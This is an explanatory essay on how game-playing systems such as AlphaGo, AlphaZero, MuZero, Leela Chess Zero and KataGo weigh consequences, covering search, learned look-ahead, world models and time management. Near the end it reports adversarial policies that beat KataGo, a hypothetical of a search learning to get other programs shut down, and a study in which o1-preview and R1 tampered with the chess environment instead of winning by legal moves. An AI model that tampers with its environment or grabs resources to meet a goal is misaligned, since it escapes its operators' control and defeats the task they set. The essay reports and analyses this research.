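| On, without search | Off | Off | 1,517 |
| Off | Off | On | 1,457 |

Removing the policy network lowered the rating by 813 points, more than removing the rollouts (713) or the value network (474). The policy network without search was rated higher than a search that used only rollouts.

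With the policy network off, the search still used move probabilities, but much simpler ones based on small patterns of stones, similar to those DeepMind had fitted to human games for the rollouts. The 813 points therefore measure the difference between good predictions of likely moves and crude ones. A search with no predictions at all would presumably have played worse.

The table can't be used to divide AlphaGo's skill between intuition and calculation, because the policy network's contribution depends on how the program scores leaves. The network added 813 Elo points when the program used both rollouts and the value network, 959 when it used only rollouts, and 522 when it used only the value network. Percentages of a rating are also meaningless, because the Elo scale has no true zero.

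Based on the ratings, the version with everything except the policy network should beat the policy network alone about 96% of the time, but it won only 52% of their direct games. Although the uncertainty is large (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 67%), good pattern recognition with no search seems to have played about as well as a search with poor guesses.

### Why a search needs good guesses

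The simplest answer to the forum question is that AlphaGo had only five seconds. With unlimited time, its search would converge on perfect play even with crude guesses, so the policy network only saves time, though in Go it saves a lot. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so looking at every possibility three moves ahead means examining 15.6 million positions. If the policy network can narrow each position to five moves, looking ten moves ahead means examining fewer than 10 million.

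Two other results fit this explanation. Running AlphaGo on one GPU (graphics processor) instead of eight lowered its rating by 709 points, almost as much as removing the policy network did. Silver and colleagues also tested a larger policy network that averaged its guesses over eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without search, it beat the standard network in 69% of games. But its better guesses didn't make up for taking 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5. When each network guided AlphaGo's search, the larger one won only 5% of games.

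The tournament can't show how much extra time would have made up for the missing policy network, because every version had the same five seconds.

Time is only part of the answer. DeepMind had trained a second policy network through self-play to win games rather than imitate people. Without search, it beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games, but the full program played better with the imitation network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people pick "a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas the network trained to win focuses on the single best one.

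A move can be worth exploring even if it isn't worth playing. Suppose a quiet move wins 50% of the time. A sacrifice has a 30% chance of being sound, and it wins 90% of the time if it is sound and 10% if it isn't. A player who has to choose at once should play the quiet move, because the sacrifice wins only 34% of the time. But a player who can first check whether the sacrifice is sound will play it when it is and play the quiet move when it isn't, which wins 62% of the time. A good guide for a search should therefore draw attention to the sacrifice.

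AlphaGo's imitation network guided the search well partly by luck, because DeepMind had trained it only to predict human moves. AlphaZero's policy output learns from the visit counts of earlier searches, so it learns more directly which moves are worth searching.

AlphaGo is still just as consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense. The policy network influences which consequences the program examines, but the program then chooses a move based on what it finds. Similarly, someone who views five of the 250 flats on the market still chooses by comparing those five. But consequences alone don't fully explain AlphaGo's play. If the program overlooks a winning move, that may be because human experts rarely play moves of that kind.

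### Playing without search

Even in 2016, a network could play Go well without search. The policy network that DeepMind trained to win beat Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, in 85% of games, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move.

AlphaGo Zero allows a cleaner comparison because a single network both suggests moves and scores positions. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the program at 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move, and at 3,055 when it played the network's highest-probability move without searching. The network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui, a professional, in 2015. That version rated 3,144 with a search running on 176 GPUs. But the network alone was 2,130 points weaker than the same network with search. If the scale holds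 over such a wide gap, it would win about one game in 200,000 against the searching version.

Search also makes a large difference in chess. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an engine that rated 1,658 using its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. The developers also produced a much smaller network by distillation, which means training one network to copy another. Ten times as much search did not make up for the smaller network's weaker pattern recognition. It rated 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the large network rated 3,114 with 10,000.

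AlphaGo Zero's network got much of its skill from search, because DeepMind trained it to match the choices of earlier searches. Even when the network plays without search, its moves reflect what millions of those searches found, so most of the weighing of consequences happened during training.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took this idea further in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on Stockfish's evaluations. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), their 270-million-parameter network reached grandmaster level without search, with a blitz rating of 2,895 on the website Lichess. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the team behind the engine Leela Chess Zero, describes this work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network.

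"Without search" could mislead here, because the network reached this level by learning a value function, an estimate of how good the options are. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) points out that a program that scores every legal move with such a function and plays the best one is in effect searching one move deep. Such a program also meets Arbital's conditions for a consequentialist, since it forecasts how well each move will turn out, ranks the forecasts and chooses by the ranking. The forecasts come from pattern recognition, but Arbital's conditions allow that.

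Pattern recognition and weighing consequences can overlap. A network that goes straight from a position to a move is harder to classify, because its output contains no forecast.

Training a network to make forecasts can improve its choice of move. *Implicit Search* presents DiffuSearch, a network that learns to predict the future course of the game as well as the next move. It rated 653 points higher than a network trained to predict only the next move, and 542 points higher than an agent that ran 100 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. Even a network trained only to choose moves might work out future moves internally, if doing so helps it choose.

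### Look-ahead inside a network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) looked for such look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero (Lc0). It studied only Lc0's policy network, without the tree search. The network is a transformer that processes the 64 squares of the board through 15 layers.

Many chess positions need no look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that probably require it. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and discarded any that a weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that Leela got wrong, because there was no reason to expect the right continuation inside the network, which left about 22,500 puzzles. Their results therefore describe hard tactical positions that the network gets right, which are a small part of chess.

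In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, it should contain information about the rook's arrival on h4, and disturbing that information should make the knight move less likely.

The researchers guessed that the network would store information about a future move on the square where that move lands. To test this, they altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the best move changed. They ran the network on the altered board, copied its internal values for one square into a run on the original board, and measured how much the probability of the correct first move fell. This technique, activation patching, shows how much the choice depends on what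 the network has stored for that square.

The third move's destination square was unusually important in the middle layers. Patching it in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to reducing the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, reduced it only to about 37%.

The second intervention was much smaller. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between squares, and one of them often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. A single number controls the strength of that link. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop in the probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 such numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

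The third intervention concerned what happens after the future move. Some heads connect squares that are a knight's move apart, and others do the same for bishops and rooks. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and stopped them from carrying information out of the square where it lands. This should hide, for example, what a rook could attack from its new square. In 60% of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

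They also trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts a particular fact from the network's internal values. Given the first move's destination, the probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not simply solving the puzzles itself.

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the information affects its move. Patching a square or cutting a link shows that the move depends on something there, without revealing what it is. The case for look-ahead is fairly strong because the probe can decode the future move from the same squares that the interventions show to be important.

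However, a network can look ahead without weighing consequences. It could represent one good continuation and play the first move of that line without choosing between outcomes. Jenner and colleagues studied only the best line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares different lines.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether the same network compares lines of play, using 609 positions with two good lines. The network gave the first move of each line a probability of about one half. Patching the destination square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other. So later moves in each line affect the choice between them, which is much closer to weighing consequences.

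Cruz also found information about the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, as in the knight sacrifice, and especially when the line ended in mate. When the first three moves all landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. A probe could also read the opponent's replies, but patching the squares where they landed had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves landed there too. The replies may therefore be present without directly affecting the choice of move, or their effect may be too distributed to detect by patching one square at a time.

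Cruz concedes that these experiments cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network might have learned that a knight sacrifice tends to work when a rook can reach a certain square, and a rule like that would also make the rook's square important. The specialised head responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or three to five, which is some evidence that the network does not rely on a long list of such rules. Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules, which might help to separate a general method from memorised patterns.

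Leela's network learned from the results of earlier searches, so its look-ahead may come partly from a search that people wrote. Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) report planning inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Bush and colleagues studied model-free reinforcement learning, in which the system gets no simulator to plan with. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) cites both studies as showing that the planning affects what the networks do. This is evidence that training can produce planning that nobody programmed, which AlphaZero's success could not show.

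### Finding the right move and playing another

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether look-ahead decides the move when it occurs. They studied the same Leela network as Jenner and Cruz and worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output favoured another. Using selection rules like Jenner's, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

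Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could identify the third move's destination with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and the interventions had similar but somewhat smaller effects. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the link from the third move to the first reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead made the correct move more likely, but something else outweighed it.

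Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. To test this explanation, they adjusted the network's internal values in a late layer so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The adjusted network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the network had previously failed and failed 129 that the network had previously solved. They don't claim to know exactly how the network produces the preference, but the experiment is good evidence that the preference affects which move it chooses.

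The preference is usually sensible, because most sacrifices lose and puzzles are collections of exceptions. In a tournament between the network's layers, the last layer raised the rating from 1,670 to 2,268, even though it was also where many correct solutions disappeared. (Ratings for play without search depend heavily on the conditions. Jenner and colleagues give this network more than 2,600 on Lichess, whereas Sandmann and colleagues measured 2,099 in blitz games with some randomness in the opening.)

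Even a very shallow comparison of outcomes would have caught most of these mistakes. The policy output picks a move without comparing the positions that would follow, but Leela's network also has a value output that scores positions. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the value output scored the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the policy output picked.

The policy output can even miss a mate in one. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a position where a newer Leela network gave a probability of 28.8% to an immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture. They traced the error to internal features that gave too much weight to defence. A tree search would recognise the mate the first time it tried the move. The researchers also found that the network processes alternative moves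 largely in parallel, whereas a tree search follows one line at a time.

Search also solves the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses to generate its training games, the most visited move was correct in 99.4% of them. The engine's default search solved them too, given enough simulations, but it needed more with the last layer's probabilities than with the second-last layer's. On puzzles that the network already solved, the last layer made the search faster.

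After the stalemate rule changes, habits learned under the old rule similarly delay AlphaZero's search. How much of the play comes from weighing consequences therefore depends partly on thinking time. Leela plays the network's first choice when it runs only one simulation, but with thousands it can switch to a better move if the search finds one.

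## Whether the system models anything beyond the game

A program can weigh only the consequences it can predict. AlphaZero predicts chess positions using a simulator that DeepMind supplied. Other systems have to learn how each move changes the game. A system might also represent things outside the game, such as its opponent, the computer it runs on or the tournament it is playing in.

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers models of how an environment changes, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together.

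AlphaZero's model is an exact simulator of the board and nothing else. If a child replaced a grandmaster halfway through a game, the simulator would still return the same positions for the same moves.

### MuZero's learned model

DeepMind built MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, to plan without a simulator. Its network has three parts:

- The representation function takes what the program observes, such as a Go board or the screen of a video game, and turns it into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
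- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and an expected result, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

Suppose MuZero is evaluating a pawn capture. The representation function turns the current board into a hidden state s⁰. The dynamics function combines s⁰ with the capture to produce s¹, and from s¹ the prediction function estimates which replies are likely and who will win. To look one move further, the dynamics function combines s¹ with a reply to produce s². The tree search works much as it does in AlphaZero, but its nodes are hidden states instead of positions, so MuZero never has to compute what the board would look like.

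To train the network, DeepMind took stretches of finished games and ran the dynamics function along the moves the players had made, for five steps at a time. Training reduced the total of

Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the steps. As in AlphaZero's training, the last term discourages large weights, and in board games the targets are the final result and the search's visit counts.

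No term in this sum compares a hidden state with the real position. The hidden state can therefore leave out anything that doesn't affect rewards, values or good moves, such as a cloud drifting across a video game's background. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if planning with it gives the same values as planning in the real environment, whether or not its states resemble the real ones. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can invent its own internal rules, as long as they lead to accurate planning.

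MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. MuZero's training searches in Go took about a tenth of a second per move, but with up to ten seconds per move it still played as well as AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect simulator. In Atari video games, extra search helped much less, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less accurate in Atari.

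Although MuZero learns its model, its domain is still limited to the game. In chess, it observes only the board, chooses only moves, and is trained only to make predictions about the game.

If stalemate became a win, as in the earlier example, MuZero would respond differently from AlphaZero. MuZero has no separate list of rules to edit, so it would keep avoiding stalemate until it had trained on games scored in the new way. Those games would be enough to teach it the change, whereas AlphaZero needs somebody to write the rule into its simulator.

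### Where the learned model fails

A fully value-equivalent model would predict the right value for any way of playing, including ways MuZero never tried in training. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of the first two tasks and 20 on Breakout. They gave each agent's model a sequence of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the total the actions earned.

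The predictions were very accurate over short sequences and got worse as the sequences grew longer, even when the actions were typical of the agent. He and colleagues also ranked every possible sequence of a fixed length (eight actions for the pole, four for the other tasks) by how likely the agent was to choose it, and found that the error tended to be larger for less likely sequences.

In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search is unlikely to find a good plan if the model predicts that the plan will go badly.

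He and colleagues then tested the planning directly. They removed the policy's guidance, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising, and estimated the value of each leaf by random play inside the model. With the learned model, this search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It had some success in the pole task, but did much worse than the same search with a real simulator. When they restored the policy's guidance, planning did better than the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout.

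"What model does MuZero learn?" concludes that the policy in MuZero saves time, as it does in AlphaZero, and also keeps the search among actions for which the model's predictions are accurate.

"What Model Does MuZero Learn?" does not test board games, where MuZero's planning works much better. But the strong results in Go don't rule out the same weakness, because the policy guided those searches too. AlphaZero's simulator returns the correct position even after an absurd move, and MuZero's model may not. MuZero has learned to predict what follows from the kinds of moves it plays, but it is too strong to say that it has learned the rules of Go.

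Yudkowsky claims that a planner like AlphaGo would be dangerous if its forecasts covered people, computers and itself. Such a planner would have to learn most of those forecasts. If its model resembled MuZero's, the forecasts would be least reliable for plans unlike anything in its experience, which would include most plans for taking over computers. Those plans would be more likely to fail, but the system might still try them, because a bad model can make a hopeless plan look good.

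### When an agent must contain a model

MuZero has a model because DeepMind designed the network to include one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves that some agents must contain a model even if nobody designed them to have one.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the full current state, the probability of each transition never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal made up of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. Some goals can be met by completing either of two sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

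The agent must also be competent at all goals up to some depth n, meaning that its chance of success at each one is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain other state. Richens and colleagues show that someone who knows only which actions the agent chooses for different goals can estimate P with an error of at most

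√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and 0.075 for goals of depth 101. Agents that succeed more often or handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. But an imperfect agent can still meet the standard with large relative errors in its model of very rare transitions.

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and the experimenter wants to find out this probability. In each bet, the agent presses the button 100 times and chooses whether its goal is to have the door open at most r times or more than r times. Its first action commits it to that choice. When r is 20, a competent agent bets on "more than 20", and when r is 90, it bets on "at most 90". The best possible agent switches when r reaches 70, so the experimenter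 can infer that the probability is about 0.7. A less capable agent may switch too early or too late, and the error bound allows for this.

Richens and colleagues tried a version of this procedure on an agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

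The theorem does not apply to AlphaZero, because AlphaZero has one fixed goal. An experimenter cannot ask it to lose a rook and then win, or to reach a particular endgame, and so cannot offer it bets. An agent may need very little knowledge to achieve a single goal. If pulling a machine's left lever always wins, an agent that always pulls it will win every time, and an observer can learn nothing about the right lever from its choices.

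The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that never needs to plan ahead. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals its next action can achieve, its choices place no useful limit on any transition probability. To choose well, the agent only needs to identify the action most likely to work, so it would make the same choice whether two actions had success probabilities of 90% and 10% or 51% and 50%.

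(Chess breaks another of the assumptions. Pawns cannot move backwards, so a player can't return from most positions to earlier ones, unless starting a new game counts as a move.)

AlphaZero has a model of its game because its designers supplied one. The theorem is more informative about systems that can pursue many goals. An agent that could achieve any long series of aims on a chessboard would have to contain a model of chess, but not of its opponent's finances. We would need evidence that a system can achieve many goals involving people or computers before concluding that it must model them. Richens and colleagues also stress that their proof shows only that the agent's policy contains the information for such a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

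The good regulator theorem of 1970 is often cited to support the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem would count even an agent that takes the same action in every state as a model. Their own result requires much more of an agent, and yields a model that can predict what happens next.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent cannot fully see. It also proves that, for agents that don't randomise, goals with only two alternatives are enough to recover the model.

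The result for hidden environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the bets concern the real states, so the agent can win one without knowing it. After choosing a side, it does as well as possible by acting at random until the required events have happened. He suggests that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for being slow. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, it might not need to know the underlying environment. His extension makes the theorem more general, but a robot or a software agent with a deadline works under very different conditions.

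### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

A system can have a perfect simulator of its game and still evaluate positions wrongly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversarial programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and searches much as AlphaZero does. The adversary learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

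The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

A second adversary, trained against the patched program, lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits (roughly, simulations) per move, which is more search than KataGo needs to be much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits per move, and 72% with ten million.

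The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. But a Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned its strategy by studying its games, then used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He could win even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but with further training it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits.

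Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which by then had run for longer. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly.

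| Version of the Go program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

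The rates don't show which defence worked best, because the adversaries differ, including in how much training they had. The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, another new adversary won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. Training on attacks also worked well against those attacks but failed against variations that look only slightly different to people.

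These defeats could come from a poor model of the game, poor evaluation of positions, or too little search. If a model is a means of predicting the next position, KataGo's model did not cause the defeats, because its search applies the actual rules and so always computes the correct position after a capture.

In games it loses to the ring strategy, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until one move before, which is clearly wrong. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal processing of a ring with its processing of an almost identical position in which one stone breaks the ring. The difference was concentrated in a few parts of one layer, and the later training on ring positions had changed the same parts. This suggests that the fault lies in how the network evaluates rings.

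The adversary wins less often as KataGo searches more. But KataGo still lost most games at ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. With unlimited search, it would foresee every capture and avoid every other mistake too. KataGo's evaluation therefore causes this particular misjudgement, which goes uncorrected because KataGo searches too little.

Tseng and colleagues found another exploit, which shows that a system can represent a rule and still fail to account for its effects. The adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones, apparently because KataGo predicts that it can capture one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks such moves as illegal.

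The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because the vision transformer had the same weakness despite its different design. A program that only plays itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistake. The defeats are compatible with the program being a consequentialist, since it still chooses moves by their predicted results. But they show that its forecasts can be very bad in positions its training did not reach, even in a domain as small as a Go board.

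Unlike KataGo, the adversary models a particular opponent. KataGo's search assumes that the other player will choose moves as KataGo would, while the adversary's search uses one network for its own moves and KataGo's network for the replies. This model goes slightly beyond the rules of the game, but Wang and colleagues built it in, and the adversary can use it only to decide where to place stones. The adversary can sometimes win even when the model doesn't match its opponent. It won 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo while still using KataGo's network to predict their replies.

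### Effects that no part of the system represents

A game-playing program affects the computer it runs on by using memory and processing time. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed to this in reply to someone who said that a chess tree search would never hit upon shutting down other programs to free up resources. He used it to ask whether a program that considers only chess moves could learn to interfere with anything else.

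Branwen imagines that the programmers forget to limit the size of AlphaZero's search tree, and it grows until the computer runs out of memory. The operating system then shuts down a program to free some, and it may pick one other than AlphaZero. If it does, the search can use the freed memory to grow a larger tree and evaluate positions more accurately. If the network influences how widely the search spreads, training might reinforce searching very broadly early in the game, because games in which this happened went better. The system would have learned to get other programs shut down without representing that they existed.

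In evolutionary computation, programs playing noughts and crosses on an unlimited board reportedly learned to make moves so far away that their opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

AlphaZero, as DeepMind trained it, would be unlikely to develop this habit. It ran a fixed 800 simulations per move in training, so extra memory would not have deepened its search. In self-play, both sides would share any benefit, so the result would not favour the side whose moves had caused it. Branwen allows that AlphaZero's network might not be able to separate the benefit from noise. He thinks the idea works better for a system whose network directly controls how the tree grows. It would work better still if that system trained against separate opponents.

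Another participant in the discussion took the story as a reason to distrust grand theories about agents. The danger depends on details of memory management that a theory of goals would never cover, and a programmer who thought of those details could fix the problem by capping the program's memory.

That is a good practical answer, but it doesn't fix the problem with the MIRI employee's argument that someone could check all of a chess program's possible outputs in advance. A list of legal moves would leave out the physical effects of computing them, and training can in principle select for any effect that improves the results.

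Even so, such a habit is much less worrying than a plan. It resembles what Arbital calls pseudoconsequentialism, since it repeats what used to work. If the operating system began shutting down the chess program instead, the habit would persist until further training removed it. A system that represented the other programs could detect the change and search for another way to get rid of them.

### General models told to win at chess

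Some language models represent the computer the game runs on as well as the game itself. In a 2025 study, Bondarenko and colleagues gave models access to a computer running the chess engine Stockfish and told them to win. In 37% of its attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game instead of winning by legal moves, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 11%. o1-preview won by interfering in 6% of its attempts. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to interfere only after the researchers prompted them in that direction.

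In Branwen's story, a program needs a long run of lucky accidents before it affects anything outside the board. The language models needed no training games against Stockfish. They already had general knowledge of computers, and they could act on it because the researchers had given them more to do than choose moves. (Training on other tasks may still have rewarded similar shortcuts.)

The study shows that some systems can treat the game as one part of a larger situation, which AlphaZero cannot do under any instructions. It does not show that the models wanted to win in the way Omohundro's chess robot does. They were told to win, and a model could have taken that as permission to use any means available. The rates would probably change if the instruction were worded differently.

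These models were also much weaker at chess than the programs that lack this ability. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for general-purpose models on the data science platform Kaggle, beating xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. The tournament compared such models only with one another, and companies have since released far more capable ones. None of the models in Bondarenko and colleagues' study had a realistic chance of beating Stockfish through normal play. A model strong enough to do so would have less reason to look for another way to win, so the rates may partly reflect how badly these models played.

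## Whether the system represents its own change over time

AlphaZero's simulator models the board but not AlphaZero itself, which keeps changing. Its estimates change during a search, its situation changes from move to move, and its network changes during training. To improve itself on purpose, a system would have to predict such changes and choose actions that cause them.

| Timescale | What changes in AlphaZero | What causes the change | Does any part predict it? | Does any part choose moves for its sake? |
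|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one search | Visit counts and average values | The backup after each simulation | No | No, though the exploration bonus directs simulations to little-visited moves |
| Between moves | The position and the time left | Both players' moves, and the clock | The search predicts positions, but nothing predicts the clock | For the position, yes; for the time, no |
| Across training | The network's weights | Adjustments based on finished games | No | No |

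### Judging the future with the present network

Suppose AlphaZero is partway through its training and has to choose the twentieth move of a training game.

1. The search judges every unfinished position it reaches with the current network, however far ahead that position is. The same network guides the moves of both sides.
2. The program picks a move, and the game continues to its end.
3. The training process then adjusts the weights, and Silver and colleagues use the new weights to play later games.

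The search in step 1 does not represent step 3. Its simulator can compute the position after a bishop takes a knight, but it cannot simulate a change in the weights.

Suppose one move leads to a familiar position with an expected result of 0.10, and another leads to an unusual endgame that the network misjudges, with an expected result of 0.06. Playing the second move would expose the mistake and might improve the next thousand games. But the search has no way to represent that benefit, so the move still scores 0.06.

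AlphaZero may still play the second move because of the noise in its training games, but the designers, not the search, arranged for that exploration.

The value output also reflects past play, because it learns from finished games that slightly earlier versions of the network played. Early in training, both sides blunder so often that an extra queen might be worth only 0.3, but a few hours later it might be worth 0.95. The network doesn't forecast this rise, and its estimate increases only as it trains on newer games.

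None of this handicaps AlphaZero in a match. Its weights no longer change, so the search's assumption that the present network will choose later moves is correct.

### Why one loss cannot pay for later wins

Training labels each position with the result of the game it came from. Suppose that losing one game on purpose would produce ten wins that AlphaZero would not otherwise get. The total would be +9, but the training formula does not include that total. The losing side's positions would all get the label −1, and the ten wins would raise the estimates only for positions in those ten games. Later searches would therefore tend to avoid the positions that led to the useful loss.

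This gives AlphaZero no direct reason to lose on purpose now so that it can win more later, as in the example Alexander and Yudkowsky discuss. Losing on purpose would make even less sense in self-play, because the same network plays both sides and a loss for one side is a win for the other.

### Deciding how long to think

Some engines have to manage a clock, so they search less on the current move to save time for later ones. AlphaZero mostly didn't face this trade-off. It ran the same number of simulations for every training move, and in the preprint's matches it had one minute per move and could not search during its opponent's turn.

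AlphaGo had two hours of main time against Lee Sedol, and its designers had to divide it up. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018) gives the formula they used. Leaving out a term for overtime, the time for move m is

a × (time remaining) / (max(m_peak − m, 0) + b)

where m_peak is the move that should get the most time. If a is 1, b is 50 and the peak is at move 150, AlphaGo has about 6,200 seconds left at move 50 and spends 41 of them. At move 150 it has about 3,600 left and spends 72. The designers tuned the formula by trying different settings, and the tuned version won 66.5% of games against a version that spent 30 seconds on every move. The best peak was in fact around move 150.

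This formula saves time for the middle of the game without predicting anything about the particular game. Other engines also adjust their search time to the position. The engine in *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) budgets its time for a 50-move game, which allows six seconds per move in a five-minute game. It may stop after half that time in an easy position and takes 50% longer in a critical one. The tree search in *Spending Thinking Time Wisely* (Ye, Abbeel and Gao, 2022) spends longer on harder positions. It played about as well as the original search on small Go boards and in Atari games, using less than half the search time on average. The chess program in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) searches more where its network predicts that a human player would stop to think.

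Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory of choices like these in work published between 1988 and 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines their central quantity, the value of computation, as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and then continuing as well as possible, minus a penalty for the computing used. When no computation has a positive value, the program should stop and act.

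Suppose move A is worth 0.10 for certain and move B looks worth 0.05. Searching B further has a 20% chance of showing that it is worth 0.25 and an 80% chance of showing that it is worth nothing. After the search, the program can expect to play a move worth 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.13, a gain of 0.03 over playing A now. The search is therefore worth doing if the time it takes would lower the program's expected result by less than 0.03. If it would lower the result by more than that, the program should play A now.

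A search that could only move B's estimate to somewhere between 0.02 and 0.08 would provide information but would not improve the decision, because the program would play A whatever the result. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) gives the exact conditions under which gaining information and improving the decision are equivalent. AlphaZero's exploration bonus is cruder because it does not depend on whether a simulation could change the move.

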